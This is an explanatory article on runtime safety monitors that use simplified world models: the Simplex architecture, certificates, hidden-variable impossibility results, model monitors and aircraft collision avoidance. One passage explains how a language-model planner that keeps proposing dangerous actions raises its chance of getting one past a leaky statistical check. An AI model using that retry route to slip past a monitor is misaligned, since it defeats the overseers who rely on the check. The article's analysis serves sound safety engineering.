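# Safety monitors that rely on simplified models of the world, and the failures they miss

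## How a fast safety check works and why its model is kept simple

A safety monitor is the part of a machine or program that determines, before or during an action, whether the action may go ahead. Cars, aircraft, robots and AI agents that run commands on a computer can all have one. If the monitor blocks the action, the system switches to a simpler fallback, such as braking, stopping or handing control to a person. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and it appeals to them most when the main controller is too complicated to prove safe in advance, as a neural network usually is.

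A safety monitor has to predict what an action will lead to, often within a few thousandths of a second. It does this with a simplified model of the world that keeps a handful of quantities and leaves out the rest. The omitted quantities usually make no difference, but the monitor can miss a failure when one of them determines the outcome.

### A car on ice

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its monitor reads the speed and the gap, and applies the brakes once the gap shrinks to 40 m. From a speed v, at a constant deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

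d = v² / (2a)

to stop. On a dry road tyres can deliver about 0.8 g, where g is 9.81 m/s², so d comes to about 25 m and the threshold leaves 15 m to spare. On ice, at 0.2 g, the car needs about 102 m. Anywhere between 102 m and 40 m from the obstacle the monitor reports that the car is safe, although braking can no longer prevent the collision. When the brakes do come on, at 40 m, the car still hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h.

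The sensors are accurate, the arithmetic is right and the brakes respond on time, but friction is a hidden variable, a fact that affects safety and is absent from the model. The spare 15 m is enough on any road where the car can slow at 0.51 g or better, but far too little on ice. A designer could raise the threshold to 102 m, which would make the model conservative, meaning that it never rates a situation as safer than it is within its stated assumptions (here, that no road offers less than 0.2 g). On dry asphalt, however, the car would then brake for obstacles four times as far away as necessary.

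### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student drives as long as the instructor can step in. The student represents an untrusted controller that performs well but nobody has proved safe. The instructor represents a trusted fallback and a rule for when to switch.

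The rule depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback would keep the system safe if it took over now. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues give the example of a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. Its recoverable region contains every state in which v²/(2a) is smaller than the distance to the nearest obstacle, the same formula as for the car. One cycle of control runs as follows.

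1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts, from its simplified model, the state the system would reach one time step later.
3. The monitor tests whether that state lies inside the recoverable region.
4. If it does, the action goes ahead unaltered. If it does not, the fallback takes control, while the system is still in a state it can recover from.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) condenses the cycle into one expression:

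u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here x is the present state, u_des the proposed action, φ the predicted next state, C the safe region and u_b the fallback's action.

Testing whether a system can still recover is stricter than testing whether an accident has happened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but it has long since passed the point where it could stop. A monitor that waited for the rule to be broken would always act too late.

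Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the prediction in step 2: simulate the model for one step, compute every state the system could reach within one step, or shrink the region by the farthest the system can move in one step and check only whether the present state is inside what remains. Returning control to the untrusted controller takes more care. In the traditional scheme, the fallback controller kept control once it took over. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the untrusted controller for some steps ahead and return control only if no new switch would follow, which keeps the system from continually switching back and forth between the two controllers.

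All of this depends on a verified fallback. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) criticizes much of the literature for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, and points out that the safety guarantees are lost without the verification. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with further checks at run time. The recoverable region is also computed from one particular model of the machine. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) notes that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, and a Simplex design made for the healthy machine may then no longer work. Similarly, when the car is on ice, the region computed for a dry road contains states from which the real brakes cannot stop it in time.

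Simplex began as a way to upgrade control systems and radars while they kept running, and factories had the same need. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a better production process, partly because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole line. Running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote, the usual protection, did not help. If engineers upgraded one copy, the other two outvoted it; if they upgraded two and the new version had a bug, the two faulty copies outvoted the good one. Sha and colleagues proposed judging new software by its effect on the plant and removing it from control when the plant went outside set limits. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced on end, by inviting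 the audience to put bugs into the control program, and found that the audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. The best-known account of the idea is Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which Crenshaw (2008) reads as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other. Later work applied the design to model cars, pacemakers and avionics, and NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for robots and vehicles built on large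 pretrained models.

Simplex offers only two options, the proposed action or the fallback. A safety filter, in the general sense, is a monitor that can change, replace or reject a proposed action. Hobbs and colleagues say it should enforce the safety limits and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the controller's proposed action. A filter on the car might slow it slightly instead of stopping it. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that such filters can switch rapidly on and off near the edge of the safe region, which wears out motors, and that the optimisation behind each correction may not finish in time.

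A preview is a simulated or dry-run result, such as a list of the files a command would delete, that a person or program examines before deciding whether to take the real action. Sha and colleagues already had a version of this, in which a new controller first ran on live data with its output "monitored but not used". Predictive guardrails for software and household agents forecast the consequences of each proposed action with a world model, a learned model of how the environment will respond. Filters, previews and guardrails all contain step 2 of the Simplex cycle and miss whatever the predicting model leaves out.

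### Why designers keep the model simple

A slow check costs distance. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover at NASA's Langley Research Center to verify a Simplex monitor for a drone that meets another head-on and must sidestep. The monitor has to order the sidestep while the gap still exceeds

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

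where D is the separation to preserve, V the top speed of each drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between two checks. With, say, D = 10 m, V = 15 m/s and A = 5 m/s², a check every tenth of a second requires 73 m of clear air. A check every second requires 100 m. A more detailed model that takes ten times as long to evaluate must therefore save at least 27 m elsewhere to be worth having. Jäger and colleagues, whose wheeled delivery robot issues a command every 50 ms, got their check down to 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, over more than 80,000 decisions.

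A simple model also makes a monitor easier to prove correct. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the work of verifying a monitor does not grow with the complexity of the controller it watches, and that engineers need not repeat it when they update that controller. This saves a lot of money and effort. But the work grows steeply with the complexity of the monitor's own model. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest possible safe region, scales poorly as the number of variables rises. On a grid with 100 values per variable, two variables make 10,000 cells and six make a trillion. Other techniques compute a smaller safe region, which is easier, or search for a new safe plan at every step. Even though Jäger and colleagues described their robot with only two variables, its distance from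 the path and its heading error, a laptop needed about 100 minutes to verify a single setting of the fallback.

A simple model is also easier to keep independent of the system it checks. *S3A* (2012) describes a Simplex design that puts the fallback and the monitor on a separate chip, where malicious software that has infected the main controller can't reach them. The same argument applies to models. If a monitor relies on the neural network that steers the car to detect pedestrians, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. A monitor that uses a range sensor and a braking formula also has plenty of faults, but they differ from the network's.

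A monitor can also be too cautious. Musau and colleagues remark that a switching rule is easy to make safe by always using the fallback, but a car that did this would never go anywhere. Maderbacher and colleagues describe a milder and more common version of the problem, in which the approximations that make a proof tractable shrink the recoverable region, so the monitor takes control away unnecessarily. Designers therefore look for a model that is simple but not too cautious, and the pressure to cut needless interventions tempts them to make assumptions that usually hold, but not always.

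### What the models leave out

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of coarse physics, the simplification in the icy-road example. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, and the monitor's equations of motion left out wheel slip. They sabotaged the main controller, reversing its steering in the simulations, and recorded how far the robot strayed before the fallback brought it back. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the monitor's own equations, predicting one 0.05 s step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path. With the same one-step check, the robot strayed up to 3.3 m in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the real robot strayed up to 11.4 m. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within 0.69 m, but made the monitor intervene earlier. The longer look-ahead is a margin tuned by trial on one robot, and the proof does not cover it.

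For other movers the usual shortcut is the constant-velocity model, the prediction that a person, vehicle or aircraft keeps its present speed and direction:

p̂(t + h) = p(t) + h·v(t),

where p is the position now, v the velocity now and h how far ahead the monitor looks. Musau and colleagues use it in a working Simplex monitor for one-tenth-scale racing cars. They compute every position their own car could reach over a short horizon, project the opponent forward at its current velocity, and switch to the fallback if the two overlap. The short horizon matters. If the other car in fact accelerates at a steady rate a, the prediction is off by ½ah², which for 2 m/s² comes to 25 cm after half a second and 9 m after three seconds. And the formula contains no intentions. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb and one about to step off it have the same position and the same velocity, zero.

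The frozen-environment assumption is cruder. It holds that only the action itself changes anything relevant between the check and the end of the action. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the arm starts to move. Similarly, a program may confirm that nobody is using a folder, and another program may open a file in it just before the deletion runs.

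Other variables are missing because no sensor supplies them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a camera image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain. For an agent that works on a computer, the missing fact may be that a folder holds the only copy of someone's records, since the command to delete the folder doesn't include that information. More computing power can't solve this problem, because the monitor must treat two situations identically if they produce identical inputs. This sets a provable limit on what it can detect.

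Finally, designers switch some monitors off in certain zones, because the model raises too many alarms there or because the fallback would itself be dangerous. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners, for instance, withhold climb and descend commands close to the ground. Inside such a zone the monitor cannot prevent any danger, however well it works elsewhere.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can let a dangerous action through, which is a miss, or block a safe one, which is a false alarm. The direction of a simplified model's error determines which occurs. For example, a model that overestimates the road's grip causes misses, and one that underestimates it causes false alarms. Often, changing a single setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The robot built by Jäger and colleagues estimates how sharply its path bends by fitting a circle through nearby waypoints.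 Using a wider window of waypoints reduces false alarms caused by noise, but it also flattens sharp bends, which causes misses. They chose a wide window for the real robot.

Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that a monitor gets right, is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions it misses when danger is rare. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor that approves every action is 99.9% accurate but misses all 100 dangerous ones.

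| | Monitor blocks | Monitor lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions (100) | 40 | 60 misses |
| Safe actions (99,900) | 200 false alarms | 99,700 |

The monitor's accuracy is 99.74%, yet it misses 60% of the dangerous actions. A monitor that never blocked anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%. Five in six of the monitor's alarms are false, even though it blocks only one safe action in 500. People who handle such alarms tend to stop paying attention or ask for a less sensitive setting. A useful evaluation therefore reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and states how many dangerous cases the miss rate was measured on.

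### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case its model allows, including those nobody thought to test. It can also show that no monitor with a given set of inputs could distinguish certain dangers from safe situations. However, Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that the guarantee is invalid where the deviation is significant. For example, the drone proof by Slagel and colleagues applies to drones that stay within the stated top speed and a monitor that samples often enough. Whether a particular drone stays within that speed in a particular wind has to be measured.

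Experiments can answer that question. They can also show cause, because the experimenter can add wheel slip and change nothing else. But they are poor at measuring rare failures. If a monitor fails in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Commercial aviation standards require the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to accumulate. Experimenters also choose the scenarios, and they may overlook the same hidden variables as the monitor's designers.

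Records of a system in service supply the missing scale and real conditions. They also show how pilots, drivers and programmers respond to alarms over the years, which laboratories seldom capture. An alarm leaves a log entry, but a miss that caused no harm usually leaves nothing, so false alarms tend to be easier to count from these records than misses.

Accident investigators start from failures that a safety monitor missed and that caused harm. They can reconstruct a single failure second by second, identify the variable that the monitor's model lacked, and find combinations of circumstances that no test included. They cannot determine how often such failures occur, because nobody investigates the journeys that ended safely despite the same gaps in the model.

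## What can be proved about a check that uses a simplified model

Engineers can sometimes prove that a monitor with a simplified model never lets a dangerous action through, provided the model errs only on the side of caution. In other cases, they can prove that no monitor with the same inputs could detect a certain failure, even with a perfectly accurate model of those inputs. Which proof is possible depends on what the inputs leave out and how the missing quantity changes over time.

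### Why a conservative model cannot miss

Write x for the full physical state of a system and h(x) for its true safety margin, a number that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For the car approaching an obstacle, h is the gap minus the distance the car needs to stop. The monitor receives only z = E(x), where the encoder E keeps some quantities and discards the rest, and it computes a score φ(z) from them. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, define φ as a certificate if

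φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach.

A monitor that allows actions only when φ is zero or more cannot miss a failure, because h is at least as large as φ. For the car, a suitable φ is the gap minus the stopping distance on ice, v²/(2 × 0.2 g). At 20 m/s, this gives the cautious 102 m threshold from the icy-road example.

The definition puts no limit on false alarms. A monitor that scored every state at minus one million would satisfy the definition for most machines and block everything.

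A designer can also easily lose the guarantee by accident. Many collision proofs treat a vehicle as a point, which is safe only if the designer enlarges the obstacles to compensate. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, instead use the vehicle's outline, a polygon that slides along a planned path without rotating. An obvious shortcut, tracing the paths of the polygon's outermost corners and treating only the area between them as dangerous, fails where an aircraft stops descending and begins to climb. At the lowest point, part of the aircraft's flat underside sticks out beyond the corner paths, so the check misses an obstacle there that the aircraft would hit. Kheterpal and colleagues add a separate test at each such turning point and prove that the complete formula flags every obstacle the vehicle would hit and no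 others.

### States that look identical to the monitor

Mootz and colleagues call the set of all states that share a z, and that the monitor therefore cannot tell apart, a fiber. One fiber of the car's monitor contains a car at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, on dry asphalt, on wet asphalt and on ice. A certificate has a single value for the whole fiber, so that value cannot exceed the margin of the worst state in it:

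φ(z) ≤ the lowest h(x) among reachable states x with E(x) = z.

If grip is at least 0.2 g, the worst margin is 60 − 102 = −42 m, so the monitor has to brake. If grip could be arbitrarily close to zero, the stopping distance would have no upper limit, and no finite score would be low enough.

The problem is more pressing for monitors that learn their own encoder. A latent safety filter compresses camera images or other sensor data into a short list of numbers and assesses safety from that list. This lets it enforce rules that are hard to write as equations, such as not spilling the contents of a container. Training determines which details are kept, and nothing ensures that they include the ones that matter for safety. Robots with such filters have failed for this reason in hardware tests.

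### A failure that no monitor can detect

Mootz and colleagues constructed a very small system that shows the problem. It has a visible variable x₁ and a hidden variable x₂:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂

Here u is the controller's input, the monitor receives z = x₁, and a, b, c and ℓ are constants. Let c = 0, so that x₂ has no influence on x₁, and let a = −1, so that x₂ grows of its own accord. With ℓ = 1, x₁ = 0 at the start and no input, x₁ stays at zero and

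x₂(t) = x₂(0)·eᵗ, h(t) = 1 − x₂(0)·eᵗ.

If x₂ starts at exactly zero, the margin stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, the margin reaches zero when eᵗ = 100, after about 4.6 s. The monitor's score, 1 − z, stays constant in both cases.

| Time | Hidden variable x₂ | True margin h | Monitor's input z | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 s | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 s | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
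| 5 s | 1.48 | −0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 s | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 1 |

A smaller starting value only postpones the failure. From 0.001 it takes 6.9 s.

The safe run and the failing run have the same past and present values of z and u. Any calculation on these values gives the same result in both runs, so a larger network, a longer memory or a faster computer makes no difference. Comparing the model with reality does not help either, because the monitor's model correctly predicts that x₁ changes at the rate u, and the prediction error is zero throughout. More precise sensors do not help if they feed the same encoder, which discards x₂. No certificate exists, because the score for z = 0 would have to lie below a margin that falls without limit.

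The same thing can happen in a standard exercise in control engineering, a cart that runs along a track and balances a pole. The pole's motion depends on its angle, its rate of turn and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues simulated a controller and monitor that received only the pole's angle and rate of turn. The pole started 0.1 radians from upright in both runs, and the monitor's inputs were identical throughout. When the cart started at rest in the middle of the 4 m track, it ran off one end after 9.0 s. When it started 1.5 m from the middle, moving at 0.5 m/s, it ran off the opposite end after 1.8 s.

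A designer can still make the monitor block both the safe run and the dangerous one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove how much this costs. Take an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Let m be the probability that the monitor lets it through in the dangerous state, f the probability that the monitor blocks it in the safe state, and δ a measure of how differently the two states appear to the monitor, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then

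m + f + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor decides from its observations alone, so its approval rate can differ between the two states by at most δ. It approves the action with probability 1 − f in the safe state and m in the dangerous one, so 1 − f ≤ m + δ. If the two states produce identical observations (δ = 0), a monitor that misses 5% of the dangerous cases must block at least 95% of the safe ones. With δ = 0.5, it must block at least 45%.

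According to Wan and colleagues, instead of trying to tell the states apart, designers can prove in advance that the dangerous look-alike never occurs, allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, or hand over to the fallback. For the car, this would mean driving only where roads cannot freeze, driving slowly enough to stop in time even on ice, or braking.

They also warn that a low miss rate for single actions can be misleading when a planner keeps trying. Suppose a statistical test wrongly admits 5% of dangerous actions. If a planner, such as a language model, proposes ten dangerous actions and carries out the first one admitted, the probability that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty attempts, it is 92%. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent; if it makes the same error on every proposal, retrying does not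 help. They propose computing the set of all actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, without relying on anything the planner reports, and admitting only actions in that set. The remaining risk then comes from the estimate of the state, and more attempts do not increase it.

### What a hidden variable costs when its effect is limited

The impossibility result requires a hidden variable that does not affect the monitor's inputs, grows without limit, and keeps lowering the safety margin as it grows. The situation is better if any of these conditions fails.

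If x₂ has some influence on x₁, the monitor can calculate x₂ from the rate of change of x₁, as x₂ = (dx₁/dt − u)/c. This is only useful if the influence is strong enough. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 1 in x₂, which is the entire margin in the example above. If the harm levels off, a certificate exists even though x₂ remains invisible and keeps growing. Mootz and colleagues show this by replacing x₂ in the formula for h with tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1. The score 1 − z − ℓ is then a certificate. With ℓ = 0.5, it halves the system's range, since z has to stay below 0.5 instead of 1.

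The most useful case is a hidden variable that shrinks when left alone. For this and other cases where the hidden effect is bounded, Mootz and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true margin:

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The term Lγ/α accounts for model error. Here γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of z, L is the steepest slope of the score φ, and the filter lets φ fall no faster than α·φ. The term D, called the fiber defect, accounts for variation in the state that z does not capture. For each z, the designer picks a reference state and makes sure that φ does not exceed the true margin there. D is the most the true margin can drop from the reference state to any other reachable state with the same z.

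In the worked example, a = 0.8, b = 1, c = 0 and ℓ = 0.5, with no input. The visible variable stays at 0.5, so φ = 1 − z is also 0.5. The hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and drifts towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. With a reference state where x₂ = 0, the true margin can be lower than φ by at most D = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model is exact, so γ = 0, and the true margin is always at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

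If the model also mispredicts the rate of change of z by up to 0.1 per second, the required margin grows. With slope L = 1 and α = 4, this error adds 1 × 0.1/4 = 0.025 to the 0.4 already needed for hidden variation. To guarantee safety, the designer has to enforce φ ≥ 0.425 instead of φ ≥ 0 and check that the filter can do so at the new limit. This keeps z below 0.575 instead of 1, and hidden variation accounts for sixteen times as much of the lost range as model error.

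The safety margin lost to simplification also grows steeply as the hidden variable becomes less damped. At a = 0.5, x₂ drifts towards 1 and the true margin falls to zero. With any less damping, the system becomes unsafe while the monitor's score remains at 0.5. Even with enough damping, a crude estimate of D can prevent a designer from certifying a safe state. Mootz and colleagues derive a general upper limit on D from the damping rate alone. For the example with a = 0.8, that limit is 1.43, and a designer who relied on it could not certify a state whose true margin never falls below 0.1.

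A hidden variable is harmless if the safety margin does not depend on it, and tolerable if its effect on the margin has a known limit that is small enough to subtract. For linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs, Mootz and colleagues find that a usable certificate is possible exactly when the safety margin is unaffected by every hidden combination of variables that grows. Designers can check from the equations whether the margin meets this condition before they train anything. The result assumes that the visible part of the system stays bounded and that no hidden part is on the border between growing and shrinking.

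The model error that designers usually measure is a poor guide to D. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small neural-network encoders on the cart and pole, half of them with an extra penalty for losing the cart's position. The encoders trained with the penalty had a slightly larger model error on average (1.29 against 0.96), but their median estimated D was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the others. The bound left a usable range of states for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the penalty and for none of the 29 compared with them. The remaining encoder was excluded because it let the cart leave the track, and the score was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge. The other 59 kept the cart on the track, so the experiment measured what a designer could guarantee, not how often accidents happen. The test was also easy because the encoders received the full physical state instead of camera images.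 The values of D are estimates from samples, so they do not amount to a certificate.

### Monitors that check their own model

The main way to deal with wrong models is to test the model while the system runs. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use a theorem prover to turn a verified model into a formula that checks whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. If it does, the safety proof covers the later state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains. If it does not, the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over.

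Their example is a tank that holds m litres of water. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a net inflow f of between −1 and 1 litre per second, and the level x changes at that rate. The monitor's two main conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε and x⁺ = x + f·t,

where x⁺ is the level measured t seconds later. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5 litres and the controller acts every second. The condition on f, which Mitsch and Platzer call the controller monitor, rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second before the valve moves. If the controller chooses 0.4, the level should be 9.9 litres one second later. A reading of 9.98 litres would violate the other condition, the model monitor, and might mean that a valve is stuck. In practice the model monitor needs some slack, because the equation ignores small effects such as the influence of the water level on the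 flow.

The model monitor reacts only after the physical system has departed from the model, and by then the system may already be unsafe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether an action would still be safe if reality departed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the real inflow could exceed the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, the prediction monitor would lower the limit in the example from 0.5 to 0.3.

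Inaccurate sensors make it harder to check readings against the model. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) have the monitor check whether any true value within the sensor's error could explain the readings. In their example, one aircraft measures another's speed with an error of up to 0.1, and the model assumes that speed is constant. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 0.2 without contradicting the model. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings would accept the sequence 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, although no constant speed fits all four. The first reading implies a true speed of at most 0.60, and the last implies at least 0.64. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor catches this by tracking the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far. That range is 0.48–0.60 after the second reading and 0.56–0.60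 after the third. The fourth leaves no possible speed, which triggers the fallback.

ModelPlex can detect any fault that moves a measured quantity far enough from its predicted value, such as wheel slip, a leaking tank or another aircraft that changes speed. Its formula comes from the safety proof, so the designer cannot forget to check one of the model's conditions on the measured quantities. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a Simplex monitor checks the controller's actions but not whether the rest of the model holds, so ModelPlex is an advance on it.

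A model monitor may detect the fault too late, however. While the car on ice cruises at a constant speed, its speed and gap change exactly as they would on dry asphalt, so the difference appears only when the car brakes. After a tenth of a second of braking, the speed has fallen by 0.2 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, which the monitor could detect immediately. But the car is then 38 m from the obstacle and needs about 100 m to stop. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always correct a bad command, because the fallback replaces it before it takes effect. If the car departs from the model, the proof requires the fallback to have stepped in at the moment the departure began. A prediction monitor would brake earlier, but only if the designer had specified how poor the grip could be, which makes the model conservative again.

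Some faults never appear in the monitor's readings. In the two-variable system of Mootz and colleagues, x₁ moves exactly as the monitor's model predicts, so every pair of readings passes. The theorem for inaccurate sensors includes a safeguard at design time, when the designer must prove that the controller is safe for every true value the readings allow. The attempted proof would fail and reveal the problem only if the designer's model included x₂. Without x₂, the designer would obtain a valid proof about the wrong system, and the readings would keep matching the monitor's model.

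The method also relies on sensor errors staying within the stated limit, and it compares the model with reality only when the sensors take readings. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far the real system can depart from the model.

### Other movers on a constant course

Other vehicles and aircraft add a difficulty that friction does not, because people or programs steer them. Many collision checks ignore this and use the constant-velocity model. Let p be the position of the other craft relative to one's own and v its relative velocity. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA) are

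TCPA = −(p·v)/|v|² and DCPA = |v × p|/|v|.

*Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) proves that two circular craft that do not yet overlap will collide if and only if the time to their closest point of approach (TCPA) is positive and the distance between them at that point (DCPA) is no greater than R, the sum of their radii. The time condition rules out craft that have already passed each other. In a simulated encounter between craft on parallel courses, the distance test alone flagged 43% of the sampled states, and the two tests together flagged 21%.

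A velocity obstacle describes the same geometry in a form more useful for steering. It is the set of velocities at which one's own craft would collide with the other if the other held its course and speed. The set forms a cone, and any velocity outside it is safe under the constant-velocity model.

These formulas are exact only while both craft keep their velocities constant. Suppose another ship is 1,000 m ahead and 100 m to one side, and the two ships are closing at 10 m/s along parallel lines. TCPA is 100 s and DCPA is 100 m, so with R = 50 m the check reports no danger. But if the other ship accelerates sideways at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of g, it moves 50 m closer in those 100 s and the two collide.

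Measurement errors can cause misses even when nobody changes course. For one crossing encounter, Dietrich and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of position and velocity from within the stated measurement error. The ordinary velocity obstacle flagged none of the possible velocities of one's own craft, yet 19% of the combinations led to a collision. The worst-case version enlarges the obstacle to contain every velocity that could lead to a collision for some possible error. It cannot miss a collision caused by errors within the stated limits, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples in each of five kinds of encounter, including one in which fewer than 2% led to a collision. It allows only for measurement error, so it would still miss a collision caused by a ship turning.

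### Aircraft that may manoeuvre

The earlier proofs about ACAS X also relied on the constant-velocity model, in which the other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at a constant speed. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners. It gives pilots vertical instructions, called advisories, such as to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The system looks up its advisories in a table with about 29 million regions and at least half a trillion cases, too many to verify one by one. Researchers instead identified safe regions, sets of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows a given advisory will avoid a near collision if the intruder's velocity stays constant.

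Small manoeuvres are enough to undermine this. An intruder that accelerates upwards at 0.1 g for 8 s moves

½ × 3.22 ft/s² × (8 s)² ≈ 103 ft

from its predicted path, which is more than the entire vertical limit of 100 ft. By then it is climbing at about 1,540 ft/min, roughly the rate that a standard advisory demands.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other in level flight at the same altitude, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min. It assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more. At exactly g/4, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 s and, if the intruder stays level, is 100 ft above it after 5.6 s (not counting the pilot's reaction time). If the intruder also starts to climb, at 0.1 g, the vertical gap peaks at 58 ft after 7.8 s and then shrinks. In practice, ACAS X would detect the intruder's climb and could issue a stronger advisory, but the proof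 that the original advisory was sufficient no longer applies.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) remove the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a two-player game. The intruder can choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit c and change it at any time. The other pilot has to respond without knowing it, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. They prove that the pilot still has a winning strategy. If a_lo is the acceleration that would be enough against a level intruder, the pilot accelerates at a_lo + c until the aircraft climbs at the advised rate relative to the intruder, and then accelerates at c.

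In another version, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed, and an advisory counts as safe only if it works for every speed from zero to a stated maximum. The intruder still cannot turn round and chase the other aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that some such limit is unavoidable, since no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

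### The price of worst-case assumptions

Allowing for a manoeuvring intruder uses up some of the aircraft's own ability to manoeuvre. With a_lo = g/4 and c = 0.1 g, the pilot has to accelerate at 0.35 g, slightly more than the g/3 that ACAS X assumes even for its strengthened advisories. If the pilot accelerates at only g/4, keeping up with the intruder may use 0.1 g of that, leaving 0.15 g to open the gap. Gaining 100 ft in the example above then takes 6.6 s instead of 5.6 s, so the advisory has to come a second earlier. In that second, two airliners approaching head-on, each at 450 knots, get about 1,500 ft closer, and the system has to warn about every intruder within that extra distance, including those that would have stayed level.

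Cleaveland and colleagues describe a similar problem with requiring every advisory to remain safe indefinitely. The system would issue strong advisories too early and too often, and pilots might begin to ignore them. They therefore also prove results for a weaker requirement, which they call safeability. An advisory meets it if it is safe for a few seconds and can then be followed by one that is safe indefinitely. This matches ACAS X, which often begins with a mild instruction such as "do not climb" and issues a stronger one if the threat grows.

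Another way to allow gentler manoeuvres is to plan for less than the worst case. In one model, the pilot's side uses an estimate of how hard the intruder will accelerate and changes strategy if the intruder exceeds it. The two aircraft could also agree on an acceleration limit. The first method adds the assumption that the system detects the excess in time, and the second adds the assumption that the intruder keeps to the agreement.

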